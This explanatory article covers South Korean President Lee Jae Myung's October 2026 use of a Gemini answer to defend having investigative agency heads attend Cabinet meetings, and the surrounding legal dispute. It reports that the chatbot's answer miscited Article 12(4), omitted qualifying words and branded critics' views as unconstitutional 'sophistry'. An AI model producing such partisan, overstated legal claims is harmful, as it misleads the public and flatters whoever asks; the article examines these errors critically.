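# South Korean President Lee Jae Myung's use of Google Gemini to defend a Cabinet policy (October 2026)

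## The two new agencies and who attends Cabinet meetings

On 21 October 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung posted an answer from Google's AI chatbot Gemini on X to argue that objections to one of his Cabinet policies were unconstitutional. Under the policy, the heads of two new agencies, one for investigating serious crimes and one for prosecution, sit in on Cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions and published answers that supported the other side.

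Lee is a lawyer by training and belongs to the ruling Democratic Party of Korea (DPK). Yi (2026) reports in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* that Lee's trials on corruption allegations have been on hold since his inauguration, and that opposition politicians want them to resume.

Gemini is both Google's family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. A user enters a prompt, meaning a question plus any pasted text, and the chatbot writes an answer.

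### What a Cabinet meeting is

The president chairs the Cabinet meeting (in Korean *gungmu hoeui*, also translated as the State Council), which deliberates on major government policy. The government's 2026 handbook on lawmaking, *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026), lists its members as the president, the prime minister (the vice-chair), and the State Council members, a rank that deputy prime ministers and ministers hold by law. Members can vote and put items on the agenda. The constitution requires the government's bills and all presidential decrees to go through this meeting, so a ministry that wants a new law has to bring it here first.

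Other officials can attend without being members. Koreans call this *baeseok*, or sitting in. Someone who sits in can speak but has no vote.

The two agencies in this dispute each belong to a ministry whose minister is already a full member of the State Council, South Korea's Cabinet. The Ministry of Justice's draft law for the new prosecution body, *공소청법안* (법무부, 2026), follows the usual arrangement by naming Chung Sung-ho, justice minister and State Council member, as its sponsor. The agencies were therefore already represented at Cabinet meetings through their ministers before Lee invited the agency heads to attend.

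At its meeting on 25 August 2026, for example, the Cabinet approved four bills, 15 presidential decrees, 38 general items and one report, according to Financial News' *Lee Jae Myung* (2026). Lee also told Prime Minister Han Seong-sook to draw up a plan for reforming the police, whose power he expected to grow once prosecutors lost theirs. In the closed part of the meeting, he criticised the rules that let short-term foreign residents make back payments into the national pension. Much of a Cabinet meeting consists of the president telling officials what he wants done, and officials without a vote hear this just as ministers do.

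Lee broadcasts part of each meeting live. Five days before the Gemini post, he defended this practice, also on X. According to La Vie Zine's *Lee defends live Cabinet broadcasts, rejects claims of silenced ministers* (2026), the newspaper Hankook Ilbo had reported that about ten ministers wanted the prime minister to urge Lee to cut the broadcasts back, because they feared that contradicting him on air would make him lose face. Lee disputed the report, saying that one minister had remarked at a dinner that public meetings were difficult, but that nobody had asked him to stop the broadcasts. He added that a closed session always follows the public one, so ministers can raise there whatever they cannot say on camera. Viewers can therefore watch the president address the agency heads, but they cannot see the rest of the meeting.

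### Why South Korea split its prosecution

The old prosecutors' office dated from 1948. Its prosecutors could open their own investigations into major cases, investigate further where a police file had gaps, and decide whether to charge the suspect. Critics thought this was too much power for one institution. Xinhua's *S. Korea abolishes state prosecution service after 78 years, launches new agencies* (2026) adds that whenever power changed hands, the office faced accusations of "targeted investigations" and politically motivated prosecutions.

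The remedy was to give investigation and prosecution to different agencies so that each could check the other, according to the justice ministry's draft. On 1 October 2025 the government promulgated the necessary change to the Government Organization Act, the statute that sets up ministries and agencies, to take effect a year later. On 3 March 2026 the Cabinet approved the government's detailed bills for both agencies, according to the reform task force (검찰개혁추진단) in *｢중수청법｣ 및 ｢공소청법｣ 국무회의 의결* (2026). The government promulgated the law for the investigating agency on 24 March, according to MLex's *South Korea promulgates law for new serious crimes office* (2026).

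Both agencies began work on Friday 2 October 2026.

**The Serious Crimes Investigation Agency (SCIA)** is under the interior ministry. Jung (2026), in *Korea abolishes Prosecutors' Office after 78 years*, lists its field as six categories of crime:

- corruption;
- major economic crimes;
- defence industry offences;
- organised drug trafficking;
- national security violations, which include insurrection;
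- cybercrime.

A seventh is the new offence of law distortion, roughly the deliberate misapplication of the law by a judge or prosecutor. According to the task force's *중대범죄수사청법안 및 공소청법안 재입법예고 실시* (검찰개혁추진단, 2026), the government cut the list from nine categories in the first draft to six in February, after complaints that the agency's reach was wider than that of the old prosecutors and overlapped with other investigators. Crimes by public officials, election crimes and large-scale disasters were dropped as separate categories. Corruption stayed in, so the SCIA could still investigate people around the president.

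**The Prosecution Service** is under the justice ministry. Its prosecutors decide whether to bring charges and then conduct the case in court, but they no longer investigate. The head of the service keeps the old title of prosecutor general, so Korean reports use "prosecutor general" and "head of the Prosecution Service" for the same post.

In a bribery case, SCIA officers investigate. If they need a warrant, they apply to a prosecutor, who requests it from a court. The prosecutor then reviews the finished file, decides whether to indict, and argues the case at trial. If the file has a gap, the prosecutor can ask the SCIA to investigate further but cannot force it to, and cannot investigate personally. Ordinary crimes follow the same path, with the police in place of the SCIA. The Corruption Investigation Office for High-ranking Officials continues to handle its own list of offences by senior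 officials.

The new system started work with much still unfinished. The Korea Herald's *South Korea launches scaled-down prosecution, new investigation agency in major reform* (2026) reported that the SCIA had about 1,900 staff, 66 percent of its intended 2,874. Neither agency had a permanent chief. The police, the SCIA and the Corruption Investigation Office may all have a claim to investigate corruption and abuse-of-power cases against high-ranking officials. Jung notes that the committee meant to settle such disputes will not exist until 5 February 2027. Until then, the three bodies have to decide informally among themselves who handles politically sensitive cases.

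The justice ministry's draft has the Prosecution Service take over the old office's business and treats the old office's acts as the new one's. On those terms, the Prosecution Service is now responsible for maintaining the charges the old office brought against Lee. One of the officials Lee wants at Cabinet meetings, the prosecutor general, therefore heads the body responsible for the cases against him.

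### How the agency heads came to sit in

By custom, the prosecutor general did not attend Cabinet meetings, out of respect for the political neutrality of investigations. But the Cabinet Meeting Regulation, a presidential decree, lets the chair have agency heads sit in, as 김 (2026) points out in *중수청장 대행 공소청장 대행 국무회의 참석 비판 목소리* in the Korean edition of HuffPost.

Lee dropped the custom on 30 December 2025, nine months before the new agencies existed. He told all agencies under ministries to attend Cabinet meetings unless they had a special reason not to. The instruction covered investigators as well as other bodies, such as the Korea Forest Service, and the acting prosecutor general and the acting police chief attended from 20 January 2026. Both dates come from 문 (2026), in *靑 "국무외의서 개별 사건 '수사·공소' 안 다룰 것…수사지휘 인식은 유감"*, a report for the news site iNews24.

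The acting prosecutor general who attended that January still led the old office, which could both investigate and charge. For more than eight months, then, an institution with wider powers than either of its successors was represented at Cabinet meetings. The argument in October was about whether to continue this practice with the new agencies, although their launch drew far more attention to it.

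The first Cabinet meeting after the launch was on Tuesday 6 October, and three acting heads sat in: Jeon Jong-min for the SCIA, Lee Jeong-hyeon for the Prosecution Service and Kim Jong-cheol for the police. The president asked the acting SCIA chief to investigate crimes by the powerful strictly and without hesitation, whichever political side they were on. By the next day the main conservative opposition, the People Power Party (PPP), had accused the president of trying to tame the investigators. Hwang Hyun-sun, a senior figure in the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party, also objected, noting that the justice and interior ministers already represented the two agencies.

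Lee answered the critics at the following Cabinet meeting, on 13 October, according to Sung Ki-hong, his senior secretary for public relations. Sung told reporters on 22 October that Lee had not discovered the argument in his X post through AI, because he had already made it openly at that meeting. Sung had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was describing a public statement that anyone could check. If he was right, Lee had settled on his position at least eight days before he posted Gemini's answer.

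Lee nominated Kim Ji-yong as the SCIA's first permanent chief on 8 September, and a parliamentary committee held his confirmation hearing on 14 October. The next day, ruling and opposition members agreed on a report that set out reasons for and against him. One reason against was his part in a joint statement opposing disciplinary action against Yoon Suk Yeol, then prosecutor general and later president. Critical members thought Kim had not explained this well enough. Lee approved the appointment on the evening of 15 October, 13 days after the agency opened, according to *李, 김지용 중수청장 임명안 재가…지명 37일 만* (문, 2026). Kim received his letter of appointment from Lee on 19 October, and some accounts treat that as the date he became chief.

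One of the first decisions he faced was whether to attend the Cabinet meeting. On 18 October, the Segye Ilbo article *국무회의 배석 논란·인사난맥 돌출… 진통 끝 출범 김지용호 '첩첩산중'* (김, 2026) described this as a test for him, alongside complaints about personnel and the work of building up the agency.

Kim sat in on the year's 45th Cabinet meeting on 20 October, one day after receiving his letter. Lee told him not to distinguish between "your side" and "my side" in the agency's work. Kim promised to establish the SCIA successfully, complete the reform of the prosecution and protect the public's rights. He started taking notes when the president began to speak, according to the News1 report *김지용 국무회의 배석 논란…李 "위헌적 억지" 반박에 野 "기가 막혀"* (이, 김 and 김, 2026).

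Lee Jeong-hyeon and Kim Jong-cheol also attended, both as acting heads. Kim Ji-yong was the only one of the three with a permanent appointment, and his presence turned a minor complaint about acting heads into a dispute about the man who would direct the country's most serious investigations. When President Lee posted Gemini's answer the next day, he was defending a seat for the head of the Prosecution Service, which had no permanent chief and had so far sent only an acting one.

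## What Lee posted and what Gemini's answer said

Lee posted three times on X about the dispute on the morning of 21 October, the day after Kim Ji-yong first sat in on a Cabinet meeting. The first post gave Gemini's answer under the heading "I asked Gemini". The second, in his own words, was about the other agency heads who attend Cabinet meetings. The third was a reply to an X user who thought the invitations would achieve nothing.

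Pressian's *李대통령, 중수청장 국무회의 참석 비판에…"특별취급이 잘못" 직접 반박* (2026) gives the posts in this order. HuffPost Korea's *이재명, '중수청장 국무회의 참석' 비난에 제미나이 답변으로 반박* (2026) describes the reply to the user before the Gemini post, but gives no time for either. The Gemini post was up by 10:15, when *李대통령 "중수청장 국무회의 배석불가는 억지"…AI답변 공개* (임, 2026) reported it. By 10:36 iNews24 was also quoting the post about other agency heads.

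### Gemini's answer, claim by claim

iNews24's *李 "중수·공소청장 국무회의 '배석 불가론' 위헌이자 궤변"* (2026) quotes the answer at length. The table follows its order and sorts the claims into three kinds. A rule reports what a law provides, an inference draws a conclusion from the rules, and a judgement condemns or approves.

| Claim in the answer | Kind |
|---|---|
| Refusing to let the two agency heads sit in denies Article 11 of the Government Organization Act and is "unconstitutional" | Judgement |
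| The demand to exclude them is "sophistry" that rejects the president's power of supervision and the way the government is led | Judgement |
| Executive power belongs to the government, which the president heads (Constitution, Article 66(4)) | Rule |
| The president directs and supervises the heads of all central administrative agencies (Government Organization Act, Article 11) | Rule |
| Heads of important central agencies may sit in on Cabinet meetings and speak about their own work (Government Organization Act, Article 12(4)) | Rule |
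| The SCIA and the Prosecution Service are central administrative agencies, so the president directs and supervises them too | Inference |
| Accepting that the president supervises an agency, but keeping its head out of the Cabinet meeting, is a plain contradiction | Inference |
| It fits accountable government under the constitution for these heads to sit in and discuss their work openly | Judgement |
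| Blocking their attendance would disable the president's power of supervision | Inference |
| Blocking it is a "dangerous idea" that would leave investigators and prosecutors in a "sanctuary" beyond democratic control | Judgement |

The paragraph numbers come from 뉴스토마토's *AI에 물어봤다…중수청장 회의 배석 불가는 억지* (2026), which also says that the prime minister designates the agencies whose heads may sit in. iNews24 instead quotes the answer as citing both the Act and the Cabinet Meeting Regulation as the basis for the right to sit in. Whether the answer interprets these provisions correctly is a legal question. The argument can be checked for gaps even if every rule in it is correct.

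The rules allow Lee to have the heads of the two new bodies sit in, because the president supervises every central agency, both bodies are central agencies, and the heads of important ones may attend.

The verdict that exclusion is unconstitutional is much stronger than that, because it needs a rule that these agency heads must attend or that the president cannot supervise them in any other way. None of the sentences that reporters quoted contains such a rule. The rule about sitting in is a permission, and critics can accept that Lee has it but think he should not use it.

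The argument also jumps from statute to constitution. The opening line accuses critics of denying Article 11 of the Government Organization Act, which is an ordinary law. Breaking an ordinary law is illegal but not necessarily unconstitutional. The only constitutional provision that reporters mention is Article 66, and the cited paragraph says that executive power belongs to a government headed by the president, without mentioning who attends meetings.

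The alleged contradiction has a similar gap. It is contradictory to say that the president supervises the SCIA and that its chief should stay away from Cabinet meetings only if supervision has to happen at those meetings. The president can also supervise the agency through the interior minister.

According to Pressian, the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy acknowledged on 15 October that the president has the authority to direct and supervise administrative agencies. But it argued that this authority did not make it appropriate to bring the heads of investigating and prosecuting bodies into Cabinet meetings, because regular attendance would damage their appearance of fairness. The quoted parts of Gemini's answer do not address that concern. They describe the critics as people who want investigators outside democratic control, which the group had not asked for.

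The wording reads more like a party spokesman's rebuttal than a legal opinion. The Korean phrase translated as "unconstitutional" is *wiheonjeok eokji*, and *eokji* means insisting on something against reason. The word for "sophistry", *gwebyeon*, implies an argument built to mislead. Both terms appear in the opening lines, and several news headlines repeated at least one.

### What Lee wrote himself

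In the post that followed, Lee argued that agency heads should be treated equally. He wrote that the heads of the forest service, the fire agency and the coast guard all attend and take part in the discussion, and that the heads of the SCIA and the Prosecution Service are just two more agency heads under the president, the prime minister and a minister. He called it a mistaken custom to treat bodies with investigative powers as special, and described ending it as making the abnormal normal.

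Lee also wrote that people need not worry because he would not direct investigations of individual cases, just as he does not tell ministers which individual permits to grant.

This argument differs from Gemini's. Lee acknowledged that a custom existed and said he was changing it because it was wrong. A reader can disagree with that as policy without being accused of attacking the constitution. The quoted parts of Gemini's answer also contain no promise like Lee's, and they describe the president's power to direct and supervise without any limit on individual cases. Only Lee could make such a commitment, so critics who want to hold him to one have to look in this post.

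The last X user Lee answered thought the president would gain no influence over prosecutors, while the opposition feared he would gain too much. According to HuffPost Korea, the user told Lee not to fool himself that prosecutors would obey him or be loyal because their chief attended Cabinet meetings. The user wrote that prosecutors see the country as a republic of prosecutors and believe that governments last five years while their own rule lasts forever.

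Lee thanked the user for the opinion but rejected the criticism. According to 뉴스토마토's *하루 새 '3차례' 반박글에도…'중수청 수사지휘' 논란 확산* (2026), he replied that prosecutors do not need to be loyal to the president and that nobody should try to make them loyal. He added that democratic control matters as much as independence in their work, and that agencies need to share the direction of state affairs. He wrote that all state administration, "whether investigation or patents", falls under the president's responsibility and authority.

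That last sentence goes further than the comparison with the forest service, because it groups criminal investigations with patent applications as work that officials do under the direction of the president, the prime minister and ministers. His promise about individual cases is the main limit he placed on this principle.

### How Gemini's sentences became Lee's

Many readers saw Gemini's sentences quoted as the president's own. iNews24's morning report mentions once that Lee had asked Gemini, then attributes almost every sentence of the answer to Lee, with verbs such as "explained" and "stressed". 뉴스토마토 reports that Lee emphasised Article 11 and called the critics' position a dangerous idea in the three posts, and mentions his use of Gemini only further down. HuffPost Korea says at the start that he relied on a Gemini answer, but then quotes the sophistry line and the alleged contradiction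 as his own statements.

Other reporters distinguished Gemini's words from Lee's. 임 attributed both verdicts to Gemini, and the body of Insight's *李대통령 "제미나이에 물어봤다... 중수청장 국무회의 참석 배제 주장은 위헌적 궤변"* (2026) attributed the "sophistry" line to it, although both headlines quoted a verdict as Lee's. 세계일보's *[사설] AI에 물어 중수청장 국무회의 참석 옹호한 李 대통령* (2026), an editorial, described the verdicts as an answer Lee said he had received. Pressian made the distinction only partly. It wrote that Lee "argued" when it quoted the AI answer, but identified the next post as one he had written himself.

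iNews24 did it both ways within hours. Its afternoon article, *이기인 "'제미나이가 그러던데요?'⋯李 폰 좀 압수해라"* (2026), presents the verdicts as the contents of an AI answer and Lee's own argument as a separate post. The next day, in *李 "중수청 지휘·감독 포기는 탄핵 사유…공개회의 '열외'는 무논리"* (2026), the site again reported the "unconstitutional" line as something Lee had said.

This mistake is easy to make with a pasted answer. The text appears under Lee's name on his account, and the main sign that someone or something else wrote it is the heading, which a reporter omits by quoting only a sentence from the middle. Reporters also normally treat what a politician posts as what the politician said, and none of the quoted sentences contains an "I" that would sound odd coming from Lee. The phrase "democratic control" appears in both Gemini's answer and Lee's reply to the X user, which makes the mistake even harder to avoid.

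The reports that credited Lee described his position accurately. He published the answer as a rebuttal, and the next day he said he had quoted Gemini to show how poor the objection was. He endorsed the claims, so he is responsible for them, but Gemini composed the legal argument. Readers will probably give more weight to the conclusion that his critics were acting unconstitutionally if they believe that Lee, who trained as a lawyer, reached it by going through the statutes than if they know that a chatbot produced the wording.

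### What Lee did not disclose

Lee named Gemini and published its text, but reports of the post omit most of the details needed to check how that text was produced.

- None of the reports quotes the prompt. Lee may have asked a neutral question about the law, or he may have asked for a rebuttal of his critics. Na Kyung-won, a PPP lawmaker, accused him the same day of getting a biased answer with a biased question, but the reports of her accusation do not quote his question either. Even the number of questions is unclear: Yi writes of "questions" and "answers" in the plural, while most Korean reports describe a single answer.
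- No report names the version of Gemini. Different versions can answer the same question differently.
- Nobody has said whether Gemini searched the web. The answer calls the SCIA and the Prosecution Service agencies that are "being set up" through the reform, although both had opened 19 days earlier. That would fit a model relying on older text, but the Korean verb form is loose enough to cover an existing agency, and a web search could also have turned up articles from before the launch.
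- It is not known whether Lee or his staff edited the answer. Lee Ki-in, who leads the emergency committee of the small opposition Reform Party, accused the president of copying and pasting it, which would mean that he changed nothing. News outlets quote very similar sentences, but this shows only that they read the same post. The "unconstitutional" line is the least certain. 임 credits it to Gemini, while Pressian gives it as Lee's statement and begins quoting the AI answer with the next sentence. The line could be Gemini's own headline or one that Lee added.
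- None of the reports carries a comment from Google.

The next day, Sung Ki-hong of Lee's office said that the president had used AI only to check what the law provides, according to 박 (2026), in *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐”*. The full conversation would show whether this was true, because a request to look up an article of law is easy to distinguish from a request to attack an opponent. Without it, nobody can repeat Lee's query. Opposition politicians and a HuffPost Korea reporter could only ask Gemini their own questions, and some of the answers contradicted the one Lee received.

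## Whether the law supports Gemini's answer

South Korean law allows Lee to have the heads of the SCIA and the Prosecution Service sit in on Cabinet meetings but does not require them to attend. Nothing in the constitution makes it unlawful to leave them out. Gemini's answer was therefore correct that the president can invite them, but wrong that excluding them is unconstitutional. It also cited one article for a rule that the article does not contain.

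The constitution ranks above acts of the National Assembly, such as the Government Organization Act, which in turn rank above presidential decrees, such as the Cabinet Meeting Regulation. The government's handbook, *2026년도 법제업무편람*, reprints the Act and the Regulation as they stood on 2 January 2026, along with the clauses that created the two agencies in October. The legislation ministry's drafting guide, *행정규칙 입안심사 기준*, reprints Article 66 of the constitution.

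| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Constitution, Article 66 | The president is head of state and has a duty to protect the constitution. Executive power belongs to the government, which the president heads. |
| Constitution, Articles 88 and 89 | The president chairs the State Council and the prime minister is vice-chair. Certain matters, including bills and presidential decrees, must go through it. |
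| Government Organization Act, Article 11 | The president directs and supervises the heads of all central administrative agencies "according to laws and decrees". The president may suspend or cancel their orders if these are unlawful or unjust. |
| Government Organization Act, Article 12 | The president convenes and chairs Cabinet meetings. A presidential decree settles how they run. |
| Government Organization Act, Article 13 | Six named officials, and any others named in a statute, may attend and speak when necessary. |
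| Cabinet Meeting Regulation, Article 8(1) | Twelve named office-holders sit in. The chair may add officials in important posts. |
| Cabinet Meeting Regulation, Article 8(2) | The chair may have the heads of agencies under ministries attend and speak on matters in their charge. |

### Errors in the citations

According to Gemini's answer, as quoted by 뉴스토마토, Article 12(4) of the Government Organization Act guarantees that the heads of important central agencies, designated by the prime minister, may sit in and speak at Cabinet meetings. The actual Article 12(4) is a single sentence that leaves the running of these meetings to a presidential decree. It doesn't mention agency heads or give anyone a right to attend.

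The nearest match is Article 8(2) of the Regulation, which lets the chair of the meeting, normally the president, decide whom to invite. Gemini's answer presented this permission in a decree as a guarantee in an act of parliament, and added a designation by the prime minister that appears in neither text. A later amendment is unlikely to explain the differences, because press accounts in late October still described Article 13 of the Act and Article 8 of the Regulation much as the handbook prints them.

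In the passages that iNews24 quotes, Gemini also omitted the words "according to laws and decrees" when it described the president's authority to direct and supervise the heads of all central agencies. Those words allow other statutes to shape how the president supervises a particular agency. Lee had included them when he read Article 11 aloud at the Cabinet meeting on 13 October.

Lee also cited the wrong article numbers that day, if iNews24 reported his words correctly. He cited Article 5 for the definition of a central administrative agency, which is in Article 2, and Article 12 for the prime minister's power of supervision, which is in Article 18. Both rules exist, so the wrong numbers don't weaken his argument. Gemini's mistake is more serious because Article 12(4) doesn't contain the rule Gemini cited it for.

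### The president may invite them

Gemini is correct that both bodies are central administrative agencies. Article 2 of the Government Organization Act gives that status to every ministry and agency the Act sets up, and Articles 35 and 37 set up these two. The president's general power of supervision therefore covers the heads of both.

Article 8 of the Regulation lets the chair invite them if the chair considers their attendance necessary. A critic could object to how often they come, because Article 8(2) has agency heads attend in connection with matters in their charge. That might include a meeting on the SCIA's staffing but not one on pensions, but Lee's order of December 2025 covered Cabinet meetings in general.

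That objection is weak, because Article 8(1) also lets the chair have officials in important posts sit in, whatever the subject. The head of the country's main agency for serious crime surely holds an important post. Lee can rely on that provision for regular attendance and on Article 8(2) when he wants an agency head to speak.

The standing list in Article 8(1) also suggests that no general legal rule bars enforcement bodies from attending, since it includes the chairs of the Fair Trade Commission, which polices competition, and the Financial Services Commission. The handbook's list of regular attendees at the end of 2025 adds the secretary general of the Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor. The comparison with the Prosecution Service is imperfect because none of these bodies prosecutes people, but they investigate companies and officials whom a government might want to protect.

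Under the Regulation, the interior minister normally sends everyone who sits in under Article 8 the agenda and the items for discussion two days before the meeting, and sends them the minutes afterwards.

### The law does not require them to come

The Regulation's wording settles most of this question. It says the twelve office-holders on the standing list "sit in", which is how Korean drafters usually write a rule that applies without further decision. It says the chair "may" have others sit in, including agency heads.

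Agency heads also have no general right to attend Cabinet meetings. Article 13 of the Government Organization Act gives that right to six officials, including the heads of the legislation ministry and the food and drug safety ministry, and lets them suggest agenda items to the prime minister. The heads of the SCIA and the Prosecution Service are not among the six, and could qualify as "other officials" only if another statute named them.

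A weekly meeting of vice-ministers examines most items before they reach the Cabinet. The decree governing that meeting says agency heads may attend and speak on their own business. At Cabinet meetings, the president decides whether they do so.

For another comparison, the law on the Corruption Investigation Office for High-ranking Officials lets the office's chief attend and speak at a Cabinet meeting when the agenda includes an item within the office's remit. Parliament can therefore give the head of an investigating body a right to attend, though in that case it limited the right to relevant business.

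Lee's remarks have been inconsistent. On 13 October he called attendance a matter of course under the Government Organization Act and the constitution. At the 27 October meeting, iNews24 reported, he spoke of attending "as a legal duty", then told SCIA chief Kim Ji-yong that he did not have to force himself to come. Lee said State Council members had to attend to vote, but the heads of commissions and agencies could stay away if they were busy. He suggested that Kim come about once a month.

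That second remark fits the law better than the first. If the president can excuse an official three weeks out of four, the official has no legal duty to attend every week beyond the ordinary duty to come when the president asks.

If Lee wanted a firm rule, he could add the two heads to the standing list in Article 8(1). That would require a presidential decree, which the Cabinet would have to deliberate on first, but no vote in parliament.

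### Leaving them out is not unconstitutional

Article 66 does not mention attendance, so any support for Gemini's answer would have to come from the constitution's articles on the State Council (the Cabinet). Articles 88 and 89 specify the council's chair, its members and what it must discuss, but neither gives agency heads a role in its meetings. Article 89 mentions the prosecutor general only because the council must deliberate on that official's appointment.

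The Regulation's standing list includes no heads of agencies under ministries, and neither does the handbook's longer list from the end of 2025. If leaving them out were unconstitutional, every government that followed the old custom would have violated the constitution, including Lee's own until January 2026. Article 8 gives the president discretion to invite agency heads or leave them out.

The argument would be stronger if the National Assembly had banned the president from ever inviting an investigator to a Cabinet meeting. Lee could then argue that parliament was interfering with how the head of the executive runs the government. But the critics in October were asking him to change his own practice, and he would lose no power by agreeing, because he could change it back the following week.

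The argument would face difficulties even against a statute. The law on the Corruption Investigation Office forbids the president and his staff to give the office instructions or demand reports on its work, which is a much heavier restriction than an absence from a Cabinet meeting. In January 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the creation of the office, treating it as a central administrative agency within the executive even though it belongs to no ministry. The court did not rule on Cabinet attendance, but its decision makes it hard to argue that Article 66 requires the president to directly command every investigating body.

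### Who may direct an individual case

Korean law has long treated general supervision separately from directing a case. General supervision covers matters such as budgets, staffing and priorities. Directing a case means telling investigators whom to arrest or prosecutors whom to charge.

The Government Organization Act makes a similar distinction for agencies in general. Under Article 7(4), a minister may directly command the head of an agency under the ministry on making important policy. The Act leaves the organisation and duties of the SCIA and the Prosecution Service to their own founding laws, so any special rule on cases must be in those laws.

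Pressian's report of 22 October countered Lee's argument by noting that the statute lets the minister direct only the head of the agency. Similarly, under Article 8 of the old Prosecutors' Office Act, the justice minister could supervise prosecutors in general, but in a specific case could direct only the prosecutor general. To have a suspect released, for example, the minister had to instruct the prosecutor general, who could object, resign or make the instruction public.

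A rule like this restricts the route an instruction takes but does not ban instructions about cases. If the new laws keep the old distinction, the interior minister could still give an instruction about an SCIA case, as long as it went to Kim.

The president's authority is less clear. Article 11 lets him supervise every agency head, and its second paragraph lets him cancel an agency head's order that he considers unjust. Read broadly, that power might extend to decisions in criminal cases. But Article 11 applies "according to laws and decrees", so a specific rule naming the minister arguably takes priority, and the president would have to work through the minister. Since the minister answers to him, the president could still supervise the agency indirectly.

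Both readings leave general supervision in place, so the president can still ask the SCIA to prioritize drug trafficking or explain why it has hired only two thirds of its staff. A limit on directing cases therefore does not bar the agency head from hearing the president's priorities at a Cabinet meeting.

Lee's promise not to direct individual cases matters more because of this uncertainty. In the reports of his posts and speeches, he presented it as his own practice and cited no legal provision that would bind him or a successor. A president who pressed an investigator to suppress a case could still be charged with abuse of authority under the Criminal Act, whether he did it at a Cabinet meeting or in private.

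### Lee's best legal argument

Lee has a stronger argument than the one Gemini wrote for him, based partly on the wording of Article 11. The first paragraph states that the president directs and supervises the heads of central agencies, while the second uses "may" for the power to cancel their orders. Supervision therefore looks like a duty. The two agencies can search homes and put people on trial, and the president is the only elected official in the chain of command above them.

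The day after the Gemini post, Lee pressed the point, asking whether he was supposed to break the constitution and give up supervising the SCIA, according to Pressian's headline. Segye Ilbo reported that he said giving up that supervision would be grounds for impeachment.

Gemini's answer is arguable if it refers to giving up supervision entirely. Article 65 of the constitution lets the National Assembly impeach a president who violates the constitution or a law in carrying out his duties, and a president who declared that he would no longer supervise an agency might be neglecting a duty under Article 11 of the Government Organization Act. Impeachment would not necessarily lead to removal from office, because the Constitutional Court held in President Roh Moo-hyun's case in 2004 that it would remove a president only for a grave violation.

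Lee's critics, however, were asking for much less. Pressian asked in a subheading whether missing a Cabinet meeting amounts to giving up supervision, and the law gives no reason to think it does. The president can supervise an agency head through the interior minister, through the prime minister, who supervises agency heads on the president's orders under Article 18, or by calling for a written report. Lee evidently did not think that supervision lapsed in the weeks when Kim stayed in his office.

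### The best legal argument against him

The critics' best legal argument is that the invitations undermine the purpose of the rest of the law, even though Article 8 allows them. Parliament put each agency under a minister and, on Pressian's account, made the agency head the only person the minister directs. The minister attends Cabinet meetings and can pass on whatever the agency needs to know. If the president speaks to the agency head every week, the minister matters less as an intermediary, even when nobody mentions a case. On this view, a president who supervises "according to laws and decrees" should respect the law's purpose as well as its wording.

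This is a reasonable way to read the statutes together, but it does not show that attendance is illegal. No article quoted in the dispute bars these officials from the meeting, and Article 8(2) covers agency heads without an exception for investigators. Their attendance also gives the president no new power over a case, because an instruction that would be unlawful by telephone is also unlawful in a Cabinet meeting. The argument supports the view that Lee is using a lawful discretion badly, but he could concede that and still keep the policy.

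Politicians on both sides mostly argued on that basis when Kim appeared before them. 라 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 與野, 중수청장 국무회의 배석 '공방'…"중립성 훼손" vs "위법 아냐"[종합]*, reports that Kim told a parliamentary audit on 26 October that his attendance was not illegal. The PPP members 라 quotes asked him about precedent and public concern, and none named a provision he had broken.

### Legal opinions and official interpretations

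The legal views in these news reports come from people with a stake in the answer. Lee wants the agency heads to attend, Democratic Party lawmakers support him, and Kim was defending his own decision to attend. The iNews24 reports of 13, 26 and 27 October quote no constitutional scholar, court ruling or formal government interpretation on whether the heads may, must or must not attend.

Under Article 40 of the General Act on Public Administration, anyone unsure what a law or decree means can request an official interpretation from the ministry responsible for it. Anyone who disputes the reply can take the question to the government's specialist body for interpreting laws, normally the legislation ministry, whose head has a standing place at Cabinet meetings. Questions about the Cabinet Meeting Regulation would presumably go first to the interior ministry, which handles the administration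 of those meetings. It is also the SCIA's parent ministry, and Kim told the audit that he had discussed his attendance with it.

An interpretation from either ministry would show how the government reads its own rules, but it would hardly be independent of the president. The Constitutional Court would be independent, but it cannot give an opinion on a political disagreement unless someone brings it a case. It is hard to see whose constitutional rights the president violates by inviting an agency head to a meeting or leaving him out.

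## The dispute over investigators' independence

The law lets Lee invite the heads of the SCIA and the Prosecution Service to Cabinet meetings, so the political dispute was about whether he should. Both agencies may have to handle allegations against ministers and presidential aides. Critics doubted that the agency heads could meet the president and his ministers every week and still treat them like any other suspects.

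These critics came from both left and right. They included People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a progressive civic group, and Hwang Hyun-sun, who sits on the leadership council of the Rebuilding Korea Party, a small liberal party. The conservative PPP and its former lawmaker Yoo Seong-min also objected. Pressian reported at the end of October that progressive news outlets were worried too.

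### Influence without orders

People's Solidarity published its objection on 15 October, two days after Lee defended the invitations at a Cabinet meeting. The presidential office had said that Cabinet meetings had not dealt with individual investigations or prosecutions and would not. According to Pressian, the group replied that this promise was not enough, because agency heads come under political pressure if they regularly hear the president's goals at a meeting he chairs, even if nobody mentions a case. It asked Lee to invite them only when he really needed them.

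If the SCIA receives a complaint about a minister who sits in a meeting with its chief every Tuesday, the chief could be slower to order a search, even if nobody asks him to go easy on the minister, and perhaps without noticing. He knows what the president wants from the government, needs the president's support for staff and money, and will see the minister again the next week.

The group also worried that the SCIA could appear unfair even if its chief resisted all pressure. If the agency closes the case because the evidence is poor, people who have watched its chief taking notes at Cabinet meetings may suspect that he protected a colleague. The agency would struggle to prove otherwise, because investigators rarely publish their files.

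Lee had said on 13 October that the government did not get involved in how agencies handled particular cases and that it would be undesirable to instruct them on one, Pressian reported. But he thought it very important to share the general direction of policy with them. He added that other parts of the government grant permits, licences and patents in which people have a direct stake, and that this was no reason to exclude those bodies from the discussion.

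The comparison with permits leaves out the critics' concern about conflicts of interest. Patent officials must also be fair, but ministers and presidential aides are much more likely to be suspects in a corruption case than to apply for a patent.

Sung Ki-hong, Lee's public relations secretary, repeated on 22 October that Cabinet meetings would not deal with individual cases. He also complained about a newspaper headline that said the president was directing investigations through them. iNews24 reported that Lee had asked investigators to use all their resources against white-collar crime and corruption by the powerful, whichever side the suspects were on. Sung asked whether that counted as directing an investigation.

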